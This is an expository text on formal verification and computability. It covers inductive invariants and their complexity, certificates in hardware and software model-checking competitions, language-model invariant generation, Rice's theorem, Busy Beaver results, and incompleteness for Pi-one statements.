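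Checking whether a condition is an inductive invariant can be as hard as any problem in coNP. Given a propositional formula φ, we can build a system whose state consists of values for φ's variables and a flag that starts at 0. At each step, the flag becomes 1 if the current values satisfy φ and 0 otherwise, while the variables change arbitrarily. A state is bad if the flag is 1. The condition "the flag is 0" is short, but it is an inductive invariant exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. If φ is Liew's formula about the associativity of multiplication, the system is safe, but every resolution proof that each step preserves this invariant is enormous.

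A complete certificate therefore consists of an invariant and proofs of its three conditions. For the counter, the step condition holds because adding 2 does not change the last bit. In practice, engineers usually supply only the invariant and use a SAT solver to search for the proofs.

### Systems without a short invariant

Some safe systems probably have no short invariant. An n-bit system can simulate any program that uses n bits of memory, and it may run for nearly 2ⁿ steps before repeating a state. Deciding whether such a system can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

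If every safe system had an invariant of polynomial length, "this system is safe" would mean "there is a short I such that, for all pairs of states, the three conditions hold". Every PSPACE question, however many alternations of "there is" and "for every" it contains, could then be rewritten with a single "there is" followed by a single "for every". Most theorists consider this very unlikely. The argument does not provide an example of a safe system without a short invariant. Flaws can also lack short counterexamples of the usual kind, because a bad state may be reachable only by an exponentially long run.

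The length of an invariant also depends on the language we write it in. Consider a system of n bits that starts with all bits at 0 and flips any two bits at each step. The only bad state has a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. The number of ones is always even, so the system is safe. Any state with an odd number of ones can reach the bad state, so an invariant must exclude all those states. It cannot exclude any others, because the system can reach every state with an even number of ones.

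Many tools write invariants in conjunctive normal form (CNF), as an "and" of clauses. For this system, a clause that leaves out any variable would also exclude a reachable state, so each clause can exclude only one odd state. The invariant therefore needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses, or about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ for 64 bits. The system is still simple, since a circuit that computes whether the number of ones is even needs only 63 "exclusive or" gates.

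Feldman, Immerman and colleagues (2019) prove in *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* that deciding whether a system has a CNF invariant with at most polynomially many clauses is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Σ₂ᴾ is the class of questions of the form "is there an x such that for all y …?" Here x is the invariant and y ranges over pairs of states. Shuvendu Lahiri and Shaz Qadeer had shown in 2009 that a more general problem, in which the invariant must fit a given template, is equally hard. So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, even a computer with a perfect SAT solver cannot always decide in polynomial time whether a short invariant exists.

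| Question about an n-bit system | What it ranges over | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does this pair of states break the step condition? | One pair | In P |
| Is this I an inductive invariant? | All pairs of states | coNP-complete |
| Is there a short CNF invariant? | Some I, then all pairs of states | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is the system safe? | All runs | PSPACE-complete |

### Searching for an invariant

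Restricting the form of the invariant makes the search easier. Houdini, an algorithm from 2001, looks for invariants that join conditions from a fixed list with "and". It starts with every condition on the list that holds initially and removes those that a step can break. For the counter, suppose the list contains "this bit is 0" for each of the four bits. The step from 0 to 2 removes the condition on the third bit, the step from 2 to 4 removes the one on the second, and the step from 6 to 8 removes the one on the first. Only "the last bit is 0" remains. Houdini needs a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, but it cannot find invariants that can't be written as an "and" of conditions on the list.

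Another method works backwards from the bad states. The claim "not 7" fails the step condition because 5 leads to 7, so the algorithm also excludes 5. Since 3 leads to 5, 1 leads to 3, and 15 leads to 1, the algorithm eventually has to exclude all eight odd numbers, one at a time. With 64 bits, this would take too long to be practical.

A useful algorithm must exclude many states at once. In binary, 5 is 0101, and one rule that Feldman and colleagues analyse drops digits from this pattern as long as neither an initial state nor a state one step later matches the remaining digits. For the counter, these states are 0000 and 0010. Dropping the first three digits leaves "the last digit is 1", which matches neither. Excluding every state that ends in 1 immediately gives "the value is even".

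The same rule can also exclude too much. If the algorithm tries the digits from right to left, it can drop the last two and then the first, which leaves "the second digit is 1". This matches neither 0000 nor 0010, but it matches 0100, or 4, which the counter reaches after two steps, so the resulting condition can never become an inductive invariant.

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability (PDR), which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, does not depend on such guesses. The algorithm keeps a sequence of conditions F₀, F₁, F₂, …, called frames. F₀ describes the initial states. Frame Fⱼ holds in every state that the system can reach in at most j steps, and possibly in others, but in no bad state. If a new frame still allows a bad state, the algorithm looks for states in the previous frame that lead to it and tries to exclude them, which may require going back to earlier frames.

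When PDR excludes a state, it generalises the state by dropping digits, but records the result only in frames where it is known to hold. "The second digit is 0" is true of everything the counter reaches in at most one step, so it can stay in F₁. It cannot move on to F₂, because F₁ includes 2, which leads to 4, whose second digit is 1.

PDR produces a certificate whichever answer it gives. If the chain of predecessors reaches an initial state, it gives a run that ends in a bad state. If two neighbouring frames become equal, every step from a state in that frame stays in the frame, so the frame is an inductive invariant.

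Feldman and colleagues study algorithms of this general kind that cannot read a system's rule and can only ask whether every step from a state satisfying α leads to a state satisfying β. They prove that any such algorithm sometimes needs exponentially many questions to decide whether a short invariant exists, even with unlimited computing time between questions. There are only exponentially many short candidates, so a polynomial number of questions would be enough if each answer ruled out half of the remaining ones, but in general no such questions exist.

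This result does not depend on any unproved conjecture, but it assumes that the algorithm treats the system as a black box. A person or program that reads the source code may get the invariant from it.

The number of questions an algorithm needs also depends on the kind it can ask. Some algorithms only propose a complete invariant and receive a pair of states that breaks it. The pair does not show whether to exclude the first state or allow the second. Feldman and colleagues describe a variant of the counter in which n extra bits determine the position of the last digit, and each step adds an arbitrary even number. The digit-dropping rule finds an invariant of n clauses with n² questions. Algorithms that only propose complete invariants need exponentially many questions in the worst case for the family of systems that includes this one.

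### Certificates in hardware verification

The Hardware Model Checking Competition compares model checkers, programs that decide whether a transition system is safe. The 2024 competition was the first to require certificates for both answers, safe and unsafe. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 319 circuits, including open-source processor designs and translated software problems.

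The certificate for an unsafe circuit is a sequence of inputs that leads to a bad state, and the checker simulates the circuit on those inputs. For a safe circuit, the certificate is a second circuit, called a witness circuit, with its own inductive invariant. A SAT solver confirms that the witness circuit imitates the original, that its invariant holds at the start and after every step, and that the invariant implies the original claim.

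For the counter, the certificate is smaller than the circuit it certifies. The witness circuit needs only one bit, which starts at 0 and never changes, and the invariant is "this bit is 0". The bit behaves like the last bit of the counter, and a number whose last bit is 0 is not 7.

In the competition, the witness circuits had on average (geometric mean) 1.74 times as many gates as the originals, and more than 80 percent were less than twice as large. The model checker pavy averaged 1.22 times as many, and its witnesses were often substantially smaller than the originals. Another model checker, supercar, produced a witness with over 7 million gates for largecounter, a circuit with fewer than 2,000. Largecounter may still have a shorter invariant that supercar didn't find.

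Checking every certificate added 34 percent to the time that the winner, ric3, needed for the 248 circuits it solved. Simulating counterexamples accounted for only 2 percent of that extra time, although about 30 percent of the solved circuits were unsafe. Nearly all the extra time was therefore spent checking correctness claims.

The extra time is high compared with the 85,900-city tour, where checking took about 1/2,100 of the solving time. The tour's certificate records most of the solver's work, but a witness circuit leaves the SAT solver to find proofs of its conditions. The average size of 1.74 does not include those proofs. A checker guaranteed to run in polynomial time would need them as well as the witness, and they could be much longer than the witness.

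Size is also a poor guide to how long a check takes. Supercar's witness with 7 million gates was checked within 900 seconds, 30 percent faster than the original search. Two of pavy's witnesses were 20 percent smaller than their circuits but among the hardest to check. For six circuits, solving and checking together took over 5 percent longer than the one-hour limit for solving. For five of these, another model checker found a witness that took less than 100 seconds to check. So a correct claim can have one invariant that is easy to check and another that is hard.

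Checking an invariant is often easy in practice, but the difficulty depends heavily on the solver. In *Challenging Certificates from Model Checking*, Froleyks, Yu and Biere chose 20 hard checks from ric3's certificates and ran the older solver MiniSat on them. MiniSat failed to complete 11 within ten hours, including one for a circuit that ric3 had solved in 0.64 seconds. The modern solver Kissat checked all 1,492 valid certificates from the competition within the same limit.

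Of the 1,536 certificates in the 2024 competition, 44 were invalid. Of these, 23 were counterexamples, even though counterexamples are easier to check, and the other 21 were witness circuits that failed one of the conditions. Eight of the invalid counterexamples were for circuits that other model checkers had proved safe, so without certificates a false alarm could have been mistaken for a real flaw. The organisers had found many bugs before the competition by testing the programs on random circuits, and at first every model checker produced some invalid certificates.

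Producing certificates didn't noticeably slow the model checkers. Froleyks and colleagues also compared ric3 with ABC, which had dominated the competition since 2008 but does not produce certificates of safety. On the same machines, ric3 solved more circuits than ABC within the one-hour limit, even when the time to check its certificates was counted.

The 2025 competition produced similar results. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports 992 certificates of safety, 9 of them incorrect, and 833 counterexamples, 23 of them incorrect. Checking took 33 hours and solving took 900, though the solving time includes runs that ended without an answer.

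The 2025 competition rules still treated counterexamples and certificates of correctness differently. In the tracks where circuits operate on whole numbers instead of single bits, only counterexamples were mandatory. In the track for liveness claims, which state that something eventually happens, counterexamples were also required, while certificates of correctness were optional (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, 2025, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*).

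These figures cover only circuits that a model checker solved within an hour. The model checker would probably not solve a circuit without a short invariant in that time, so the small average certificate size is weak evidence of how common such circuits are.

### Certificates in software verification

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) is the counterpart for programs, mostly written in C. A verifier must supply a witness with its answer where the competition supports a suitable format. A violation witness describes a run that leads to an error. A correctness witness contains loop invariants, but it is closer to a hint than to a complete certificate because the invariants don't have to be inductive. The program that checks the witness, called a validator, may have to strengthen the invariants first.

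*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that verifiers produced 229,118 witnesses for C programs that year. A validator could use 1.5 minutes of processor time to check a violation witness and 5 minutes to check a correctness witness. The limit for correctness witnesses had been 15 minutes, the same time a verifier gets to solve the original problem. The organisers reduced it to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the problem is to solve.

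Actual checking times differ less than these limits do. The validator CPAchecker took 380 hours for the 73,398 correctness witnesses it solved in the newer formats, or about 19 seconds each. It took 86 hours for 23,916 violation witnesses, or about 13 seconds each. Another validator, Goblint, averaged about 2.5 seconds per correctness witness. These averages are only a rough comparison because the witnesses came from different problems and each tool failed on some.

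The organisers are also less certain which witnesses are right than their counterparts in the hardware competition. For most witnesses, they have no independent answer and rely on a vote by validators, which counts if at least two reach a verdict and at least 75 percent of those agree.

Many correct answers never receive a confirmed certificate. In the category for unreachable errors, ESBMC-kind came second with 7,273 solved problems. It also gave the right answer to 2,456 others, but no validator confirmed the required witness, so a quarter of its correct answers earned nothing. The total does not show whether the failures came from the witnesses or the validators.

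For whole classes of programs, the competition cannot require correctness witnesses because no supported format exists.

| Claim about a C program | Correctness witness | Violation witness |
|---|---|---|
| An error is unreachable, in most sequential programs | Supported | Supported |
| The same, in the categories for arrays, floating-point numbers or heap memory | None | Supported |
| Memory use is safe | None | Supported |
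| Parallel threads never access the same data in conflict | None | Supported |
| The program always terminates | On trial, not counted in scores | Supported |

In the categories without a format, the verifier gets full marks for "correct" if its answer matches the expected one. This works in a competition, where the organisers usually know the answer in advance, but not for a new program.

These gaps are limits of the standard formats, not evidence that claims about memory have no short certificates. An invariant for a linked list has to describe which memory cells point to which others, and the formats have no agreed way to write this. Some verifiers already reason about such structures with separation logic, which was designed for them. Beyer and Strejček treat the missing formats as research goals, and the newest format has added support for parallel programs and termination. But no format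 can give every safe system a short invariant if PSPACE is larger than Σ₂ᴾ, and none can make every invariant quick to confirm if NP differs from coNP.

Hardware is ahead partly because of the choice of language. When researchers discussed founding a competition in 2006, Daniel Kröning and Armin Biere argued for circuits made of gates because their meaning is simple and clear, while Dirk Beyer proposed C. Froleyks and colleagues recall that C's complex semantics made it much harder to master, and the first software competition did not take place until 2012. SV-COMP has now added trial problems in SV-LIB, a new format that has a precise formal meaning and can express programs, specifications and witnesses.

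### Invariants from language models

Feldman and colleagues note that people often call finding an invariant the "Eureka!" step of verification. A language model can read a program and guess an invariant, and a checker can reject wrong guesses.

*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) tested how well language models write invariants for specifications in the input language of SMT solvers, which are SAT solvers extended to handle arithmetic and other theories. Models produced verified invariants in up to 49 percent of cases when given a series of guiding instructions, and in 76 percent when the prompt instead included a few worked examples. The study also tested whether a model can repair an incorrect invariant using feedback from the verifier.

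*Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) combined an SMT solver with models optimised for reasoning and found invariants for every program in the Code2Inv benchmark. LEMUR, an influential earlier system, had used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to propose invariants. *Loop Invariant Generation* attributes its gains mainly to better models, not to the verifier.

A true condition may not help the proof. For example, "any value at all" holds throughout the counter's run but doesn't exclude 7. *Quokka* (2025) therefore measures whether a model's invariant makes verification faster. It queries an ordinary verifier twice, once to confirm that the proposed condition is invariant and once to prove the original claim with its help. It then compares the total time with that of a run without the model. To train models for this task, *Quokka* used 3,589 examples that had passed a verifier-based filter.

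A wrong guess may also contain useful parts. If a model proposes "the value is even and below 10" for the counter, the step from 8 to 10 breaks it, but "the value is even" is all we need. LaM4Inv, an earlier system that *Quokka* describes, splits a model's proposals into parts, discards some and recombines the rest.

The success rates of 49, 76 and 100 percent don't form a trend, because the experiments used different models, prompts and tests. Code2Inv is public, so a model's training data may have included its programs or their invariants. If so, 100 percent would be a poor forecast for new programs, but the checked invariants would still be valid.

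The black-box lower bound of Feldman and colleagues does not apply to these models, because the models take the program itself as input. Their Σ₂ᴾ result does apply, so no efficient proposer, human or machine, can find a short invariant for every system that has one unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Neither result rules out finding invariants for most of the loops that programmers write. When a model fails to find an invariant, however, the failure gives no information about whether the program is safe.

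## Rice's theorem and undecidable properties of programs

The hardware systems that inductive invariants certify have a fixed number of bits, so a computer could in principle check every state. An ordinary program can receive inputs of any length, and on an idealised computer it can always get more memory and may run forever. For many correctness claims about such programs, no general checking method exists, however much time is available. A question is decidable if some program always answers it correctly after finitely many steps, and undecidable otherwise.

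### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program p ever stops on a given input x. Suppose a program halts(p, x) always gave the right answer. We could then write a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and calls halts(p, p). q loops forever if the answer is "yes" and stops if it is "no".

Now we run q on its own text. If q stops, then halts(q, q) returned "no", which was wrong. If q runs forever, then halts(q, q) returned "yes", which was also wrong. So the program "halts" cannot exist.

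Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that neither the problem nor this argument appears there. Stephen Kleene published the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Turing did prove that no program can decide whether any program will ever print a given symbol. This is almost the same problem, because we can make any program print a special symbol just before it stops.

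### The theorem and its proof

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a far more general result. In its modern form, Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. It uses two terms:

- A property is semantic if two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Two programs compute the same function if, on every input, they return the same output or both run for ever.
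- A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not.

Let φₘ be the function that program number m computes, and let P be the set of programs with a given property. The property is semantic if, whenever φₘ = φₙ, programs m and n are either both in P or both outside it. "This program solves the halting problem" is semantic but trivial, since it is false of every program, so a checker can always answer "no" without reading the program.

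The property "never returns the forbidden string F, on any input" is semantic and non-trivial. Suppose a checker could decide it. We could then find out whether any program a halts on any input i, in three steps:

1. Write a program t that ignores its own input, runs a on i, discards the result and returns F.
2. Give the text of t to the checker, without running t.
3. If the checker answers that t never returns F, then a never halts on i. If it answers that t can return F, then a does halt on i, because t returns F only after a has finished.

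This would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

The same method works for every other non-trivial semantic property. Since the property is non-trivial, there is a program b that differs from a program that loops forever on every input in whether it has the property. We write a program t that first runs a on i and then runs b on t's own input. If a halts on i, t computes the same function as b. Otherwise, it computes the same function as the endless loop. Because the property is semantic, the checker's answer for t shows whether a halts on i. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) needs only one explicit program that has the property and one that lacks it, so it doesn't need to determine whether the endless loop has the property.

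The difficulty doesn't depend on endless loops. We can change t so that, on input n, it runs a on i for only n steps, then returns F if a has finished and "OK" if it hasn't. This t always stops, but it returns F on some input exactly when a halts on i. Some questions become decidable for programs that always stop, such as whether the program returns F on input 0, because we can run it to find out. But Rice proved that every non-trivial property of the whole set of values a program returns remains undecidable. These properties are undecidable even for primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed in advance.

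### Program length and running time

Program length is not semantic, because adding an unused line makes a program longer without changing what it computes. It can be decided by counting characters. "The text contains F" can be decided by searching the text, but it is a poor substitute for "the program can return F", because a program can assemble F from single letters or mention F only in a comment.

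Running time is not a semantic property either, since a fast and a slow program can compute the same function (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024, *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*). Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to running time, but this does not make it decidable. In *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Gajser (2013) settled many such cases with separate proofs for Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write one symbol at a time on endless tapes.

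Whether a machine always stops within five steps is decidable, because it can read at most five symbols of its input in that time, so testing every input of up to five symbols is enough. But for machines with several tapes, it is undecidable whether a machine always stops within n + 1 steps on inputs of length n. Given a program P that takes no input, Gajser constructs a machine that simulates the first n + 1 steps of P on an input of length n. The machine loops forever if P halts within those steps, and otherwise stops on time. It therefore meets the limit on every input if and only if P never halts.

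Whether a machine runs in polynomial time is also undecidable. For one-tape machines, we can decide whether a machine always halts within Cn + D steps on inputs of length n, for any given whole numbers C and D. The question becomes undecidable for limits that grow at least as fast as n log n and always allow at least n + 1 steps.

Rice's theorem does apply if we ask instead whether some polynomial-time program computes the same function as the given one. This property is semantic because it depends only on the function, and it is non-trivial, so it is undecidable.

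### Which answers a computer can confirm

Undecidability means that no program always gives the right answer, but a program may still be able to confirm one of the two answers. A set is recursively enumerable (RE) if some program outputs "yes" after finitely many steps for every member and never outputs "yes" for a non-member, though it may run for ever on non-members. A set is co-recursively enumerable (co-RE) if its complement is RE.

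The programs that can return F form a recursively enumerable (RE) set. To recognise such a program, we run it on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. We limit the steps because a run might never end, which would keep us from reaching the later inputs. If any input makes the program return F, we eventually find it. That input and the number of steps form a certificate that anyone can check.

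The programs that never return F therefore form a co-RE set. If this set were also RE, we could run both recognition procedures side by side until one accepted, and the property would be decidable, which contradicts Rice's theorem. So RE ≠ co-RE is a theorem, while its counterpart NP ≠ coNP is still a conjecture. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) lists "does this machine accept some input?" as RE-complete, meaning that a computer can translate every RE question into it. If the machine must stop within a polynomial number of steps and the input must be short, the same question is NP-complete.

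Allowing longer certificates does not help. Suppose a reliable checker that always finishes accepted some finite certificate for every program that never returns F. We could then confirm any such program by trying every string as a certificate until the checker accepted one. The set of these programs would then be RE, which it isn't. Every reliable checker therefore leaves some compliant programs without any certificate. A similar argument shows that some true mathematical statements have no proof from a given set of axioms.

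For other properties, neither answer can always be confirmed. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, and prints one digit for each pair it finds. Running the program can't settle whether it prints infinitely many digits, because at any point it might print another digit or never print one again. Turing's 1936 paper was mainly about this kind of question, which is strictly harder than the halting problem.

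| Claim about a program | Can a computer always confirm it if true? | Can a computer always refute it if false? |
|---|---|---|
| Its text has at most 1,000 characters | Yes | Yes |
| It halts on input 0 | Yes | No |
| It never returns F | No | Yes |
| It never returns a wrong square | No | Yes |
| It returns the square of every whole number | No | No |

The last two rows differ because a program can fail to return a square by running forever. A wrong answer is a counterexample we can check, but no finite run proves that the program will never return an answer.

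By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a semantic property is RE exactly when a computer can generate a list of finite input-output tables that characterises it, meaning that a program has the property if and only if its behaviour includes every row of at least one table. Rice had already described such lists and conjectured that they exist for every RE semantic property. For "returns F on some input", each table needs only one row. "Never returns F" has no such list, because a program can match any finite table and still return F on an input outside it. Even a general method that reads the source code can therefore recognise only those semantic properties that finitely many test results can establish. For other properties, a method can still confirm that some programs have them, as proofs by inductive invariant do.

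### Particular programs

Whether one particular program halts on one particular input is always decidable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. Undecidability arises only when one method must handle infinitely many cases. These may be different programs, or different inputs to a single program, such as an interpreter that can run any other program. Rice wrote that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions", and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) includes a similar caution when it applies his theorem to AI.

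Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, settled whether each of 181,385,789 Turing machines halts when started on a blank tape. These are the machines with five states and two symbols, with redundant variants removed. Among those that halt, the longest run takes 47,176,870 steps. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove this number. The proof assistant Coq checked the result for every machine.

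Thirteen of the machines needed individual proofs that they never halt. One of them starts repeating itself only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many to simulate directly. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* reports that 608 six-state machines were still unsolved on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. One of them is Antihydra, whose behaviour depends on a sequence of numbers that starts at 8. If a number x is even, the next one is 3x/2, and if x is odd, the next one is (3x − 1)/2. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A rough calculation puts the chance of this below one in 10 to the power of 224 million. Nobody has proved that it never happens, although Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof.

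### Programs with fixed memory

Rice's theorem does not cover programs with a fixed amount of memory. A program with n bits of memory, including its current position in the code, has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. We can therefore decide whether it halts by running it and counting the steps.

Every physical computer has finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to real software, but this is of little practical help. Even one kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, so the difficulty becomes how much computation the check needs. For example, the model checker ric3 works on circuits with a fixed number of bits, so when it fails to finish within the competition's one-hour limit, the obstacle is time, not undecidability.

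Dantsin and Wolpert prove a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence of inputs step by step. The networks in their model can store numbers of any size and run for any length of time, so the theorem does not cover a network that stores a fixed quantity of 16-bit numbers.

### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

A checker can always finish and never be wrong if it is allowed to leave some cases undecided. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that read a Turing machine and return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Each specialises in one kind of endless behaviour, and most look for an inductive invariant that rules out halting. The five-state proof passed the machines through a series of these programs, so that later programs could often decide machines that earlier ones had not.

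By Rice's theorem, any such checker for a non-trivial semantic property must answer "don't know" for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many exceptions, a table could supply their answers, and the property would be decidable. But the exceptions need not include the programs that people write.

### Languages that exclude violations

Designers can also create a programming language in which every program complies. A compiler could enforce "never returns F" by adding a filter at the end of every program that replaces F with an empty string. Anyone can recognise a program with this filter, and programs that would never have returned F behave exactly as before. Java similarly checks every array position before reading it and raises an error if the position lies outside the array.

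This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because some compliant programs lack the filter, and no method recognises all of them. Rice distinguished between listing at least one program for each permitted behaviour and listing every program that has a permitted behaviour. The filter makes the first kind of list possible.

No filter can do the same for "halts on every input", because it would have to determine when to stop waiting for a program to halt. Coq, a proof assistant and programming language, accepts a recursive function only if it can confirm that the recursion ends, for instance because each call works on a smaller piece of the data. As a result, Coq cannot express some functions that an ordinary program could compute while always halting. Suppose f₁, f₂, f₃, … is a list of all the Coq functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. The function that turns n into fₙ(n) + 1 also always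 halts, but it differs from each fₙ on input n, so it is not on the list.

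## Universal statements that one instance refutes and no proof may establish

The claim that a program never returns the string F covers infinitely many inputs, but a single run that returns F refutes it. Many famous conjectures have the same form. They are Pi-one statements, which are claims that every natural number passes a test that a computer can run on each number in finite time.

One example is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. To test 28, a computer tries pairs of numbers that add up to 28 until it finds two primes, such as 5 and 23. An even number without such a pair would refute the conjecture, and nobody has found one.

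Another example is the consistency of a formal theory. A formal theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if no derivation ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. We can number all finite strings of symbols, and string n passes the test if it is not a derivation of 0 = 1. The statement that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms of mathematics, is consistent is therefore a Pi-one statement.

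Every Pi-one statement is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts. The program tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts at the first number that fails. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Turing machine that does this for Goldbach's conjecture with only 25 states. Conversely, "program p never halts" is a Pi-one statement, because we can test each number n by checking whether p is still running after n steps.

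### Why refutation always works and proof may not

If a Pi-one statement is false, some number fails the test, and a program that tries every number in turn will find one that fails after finitely many steps. A record of that run proves the statement false. Any theory that includes basic arithmetic can express this proof, since each step is only a calculation. Every false Pi-one statement therefore has a certificate, and one checker can verify all of these certificates.

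If someone proved that ZF can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture would be true, because ZF could refute it if it were false. The same argument does not work for the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, because no finite computation could refute that claim.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that true Pi-one statements do not always have proofs. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a version that uses Turing machines. Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. We build a machine M that goes through all the proofs in T and halts if it finds a proof of F, the sentence "M never halts". M can refer to itself because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text.

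1. Suppose T has a proof of F. M eventually finds it and halts.
2. The record of M's run then gives a proof in T that M halts. This contradicts F, so T is inconsistent.
3. But T is consistent, so it has no proof of F. M therefore searches forever, and F is true.

T is usually strong enough to express this argument, so it can prove "if T is consistent, then M never halts". If T could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that M never halts. So no such theory can prove its own consistency if it is consistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. ZF can prove that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

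Whether a statement is provable depends on the theory. If we add F to T as an axiom, F has a one-line proof, just as a checker can store the fact that a particular sorting network is correct. But some other true statement is unprovable in the new theory.

### Counterexamples in number theory

One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. It has to be finite, but it can be enormous.

In 1919 George Pólya studied the claim that, for every n ≥ 2, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. When n is 10, exactly half do (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8). According to *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function* (2011), Pólya checked the claim up to 1,500, and Lehmer had extended this to 600,000 by 1956. Haselgrove proved the claim false in 1958, and Tanaka found the smallest counterexample, 906,150,257, in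 1980.

This number has only nine digits, but the obvious way to confirm that it is a counterexample is to count the prime factors of more than 900 million numbers. A computer can do this, but the example shows that a short counterexample to a Pi-one statement is not always quick to check.

Mertens's conjecture, from 1897, is similar but ignores all numbers divisible by a square greater than 1. M(x) is the count of remaining numbers up to x with an even number of prime factors, minus the count with an odd number. For example, M(10) = 3 − 4 = −1, because 1, 6 and 10 have an even number of prime factors and 2, 3, 5 and 7 have an odd number. The conjecture is that M(x) stays strictly between −√x and √x for every x greater than 1.

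In *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* (1985), Odlyzko and te Riele showed that M(x)/√x exceeds 1.06 infinitely often. This ratio behaves roughly like a sum of waves whose frequencies come from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes. Odlyzko and te Riele used extensive computations to show that enough of these waves peak together, but did not find a specific x that breaks the conjecture.

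Nobody has since found a specific counterexample to the Mertens conjecture. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, calculated M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶ without finding one. From x = 33 to the end of that range, |M(x)| stayed within 0.571√x, well below the conjectured limit of √x. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) takes this bound from Hurst's work. Yet Hurst also proved that M(x)/√x rises above 1.82 and falls below −1.83 infinitely often.

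Kim and Nguyen (2025) proved in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* that the smallest counterexample is at most about exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹). A number that size has about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ digits and would take some 3.5 million terabytes to store. Earlier researchers had conjectured a far larger value, exp(5.15 × 10²³), by extrapolating from the peaks of M(x)/√x. The smallest counterexample could be far below Kim and Nguyen's bound, but it has at least 17 digits. The published disproof is a usable certificate that the conjecture is false, even though the smallest counterexample may be too long to write down.

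### Why no formula limits their size

No computable function b(s), however fast it grows, gives an upper limit on the smallest counterexample to every false Pi-one statement of length s. If one did, we could decide any Pi-one statement of length s by testing all numbers up to b(s). Since "program p never halts" is a Pi-one statement, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A claim about all strings of n bits can be settled by testing all 2ⁿ of them, though this may take too long. For Pi-one statements in general, there is no computable bound on how many successful tests are enough to prove one.

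Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a particular statement holds above some limit, which leaves only finitely many cases to check. Harald Helfgott's generally accepted 2013 proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes uses a theoretical argument for numbers from 10²⁷ upwards and a computer check for the smaller ones. No one has found such a limit for Goldbach's conjecture.

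### Chaitin's theorem

Incompleteness can affect almost every statement of a given form. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. The statement "no program shorter than L bits prints x" is a Pi-one statement because a computer can check whether any given program of that length prints x within any given number of steps. One program shorter than L bits that prints x refutes it.

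The statement "no program shorter than L bits prints this string" is true of nearly all strings at least L + 20 bits long, because there are fewer than 2ᴸ such programs and each prints at most one string. For example, fewer than one in a million of the million-bit strings have a program shorter than 999,980 bits.

In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that, for every consistent theory T of the kind described above, there is an L beyond which T cannot prove any of these statements. Suppose a program searches the proofs in T for the first one that shows "no program shorter than L bits prints x" for some x, and then prints that x. Suppose also that the program needs 10,000 bits, plus the bits required to write L. If L is 10,015, which takes 14 bits in binary, the program has 10,014 bits, one fewer than L.

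If T had a proof of the statement for any x, this program would find the first such proof and print its x. A program shorter than 10,015 bits would then print a string that T proves no such program can print. The record of the run would give a proof in T that the statement is false, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore has no proof that any particular string needs at least 10,015 bits.

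If we toss a coin a million times and write down the results, the chance that a program shorter than 10,015 bits prints them is less than one in 2⁹⁸⁹⁹⁸⁵. So it is almost certainly true that no program that short prints them, but T cannot prove this for any string.

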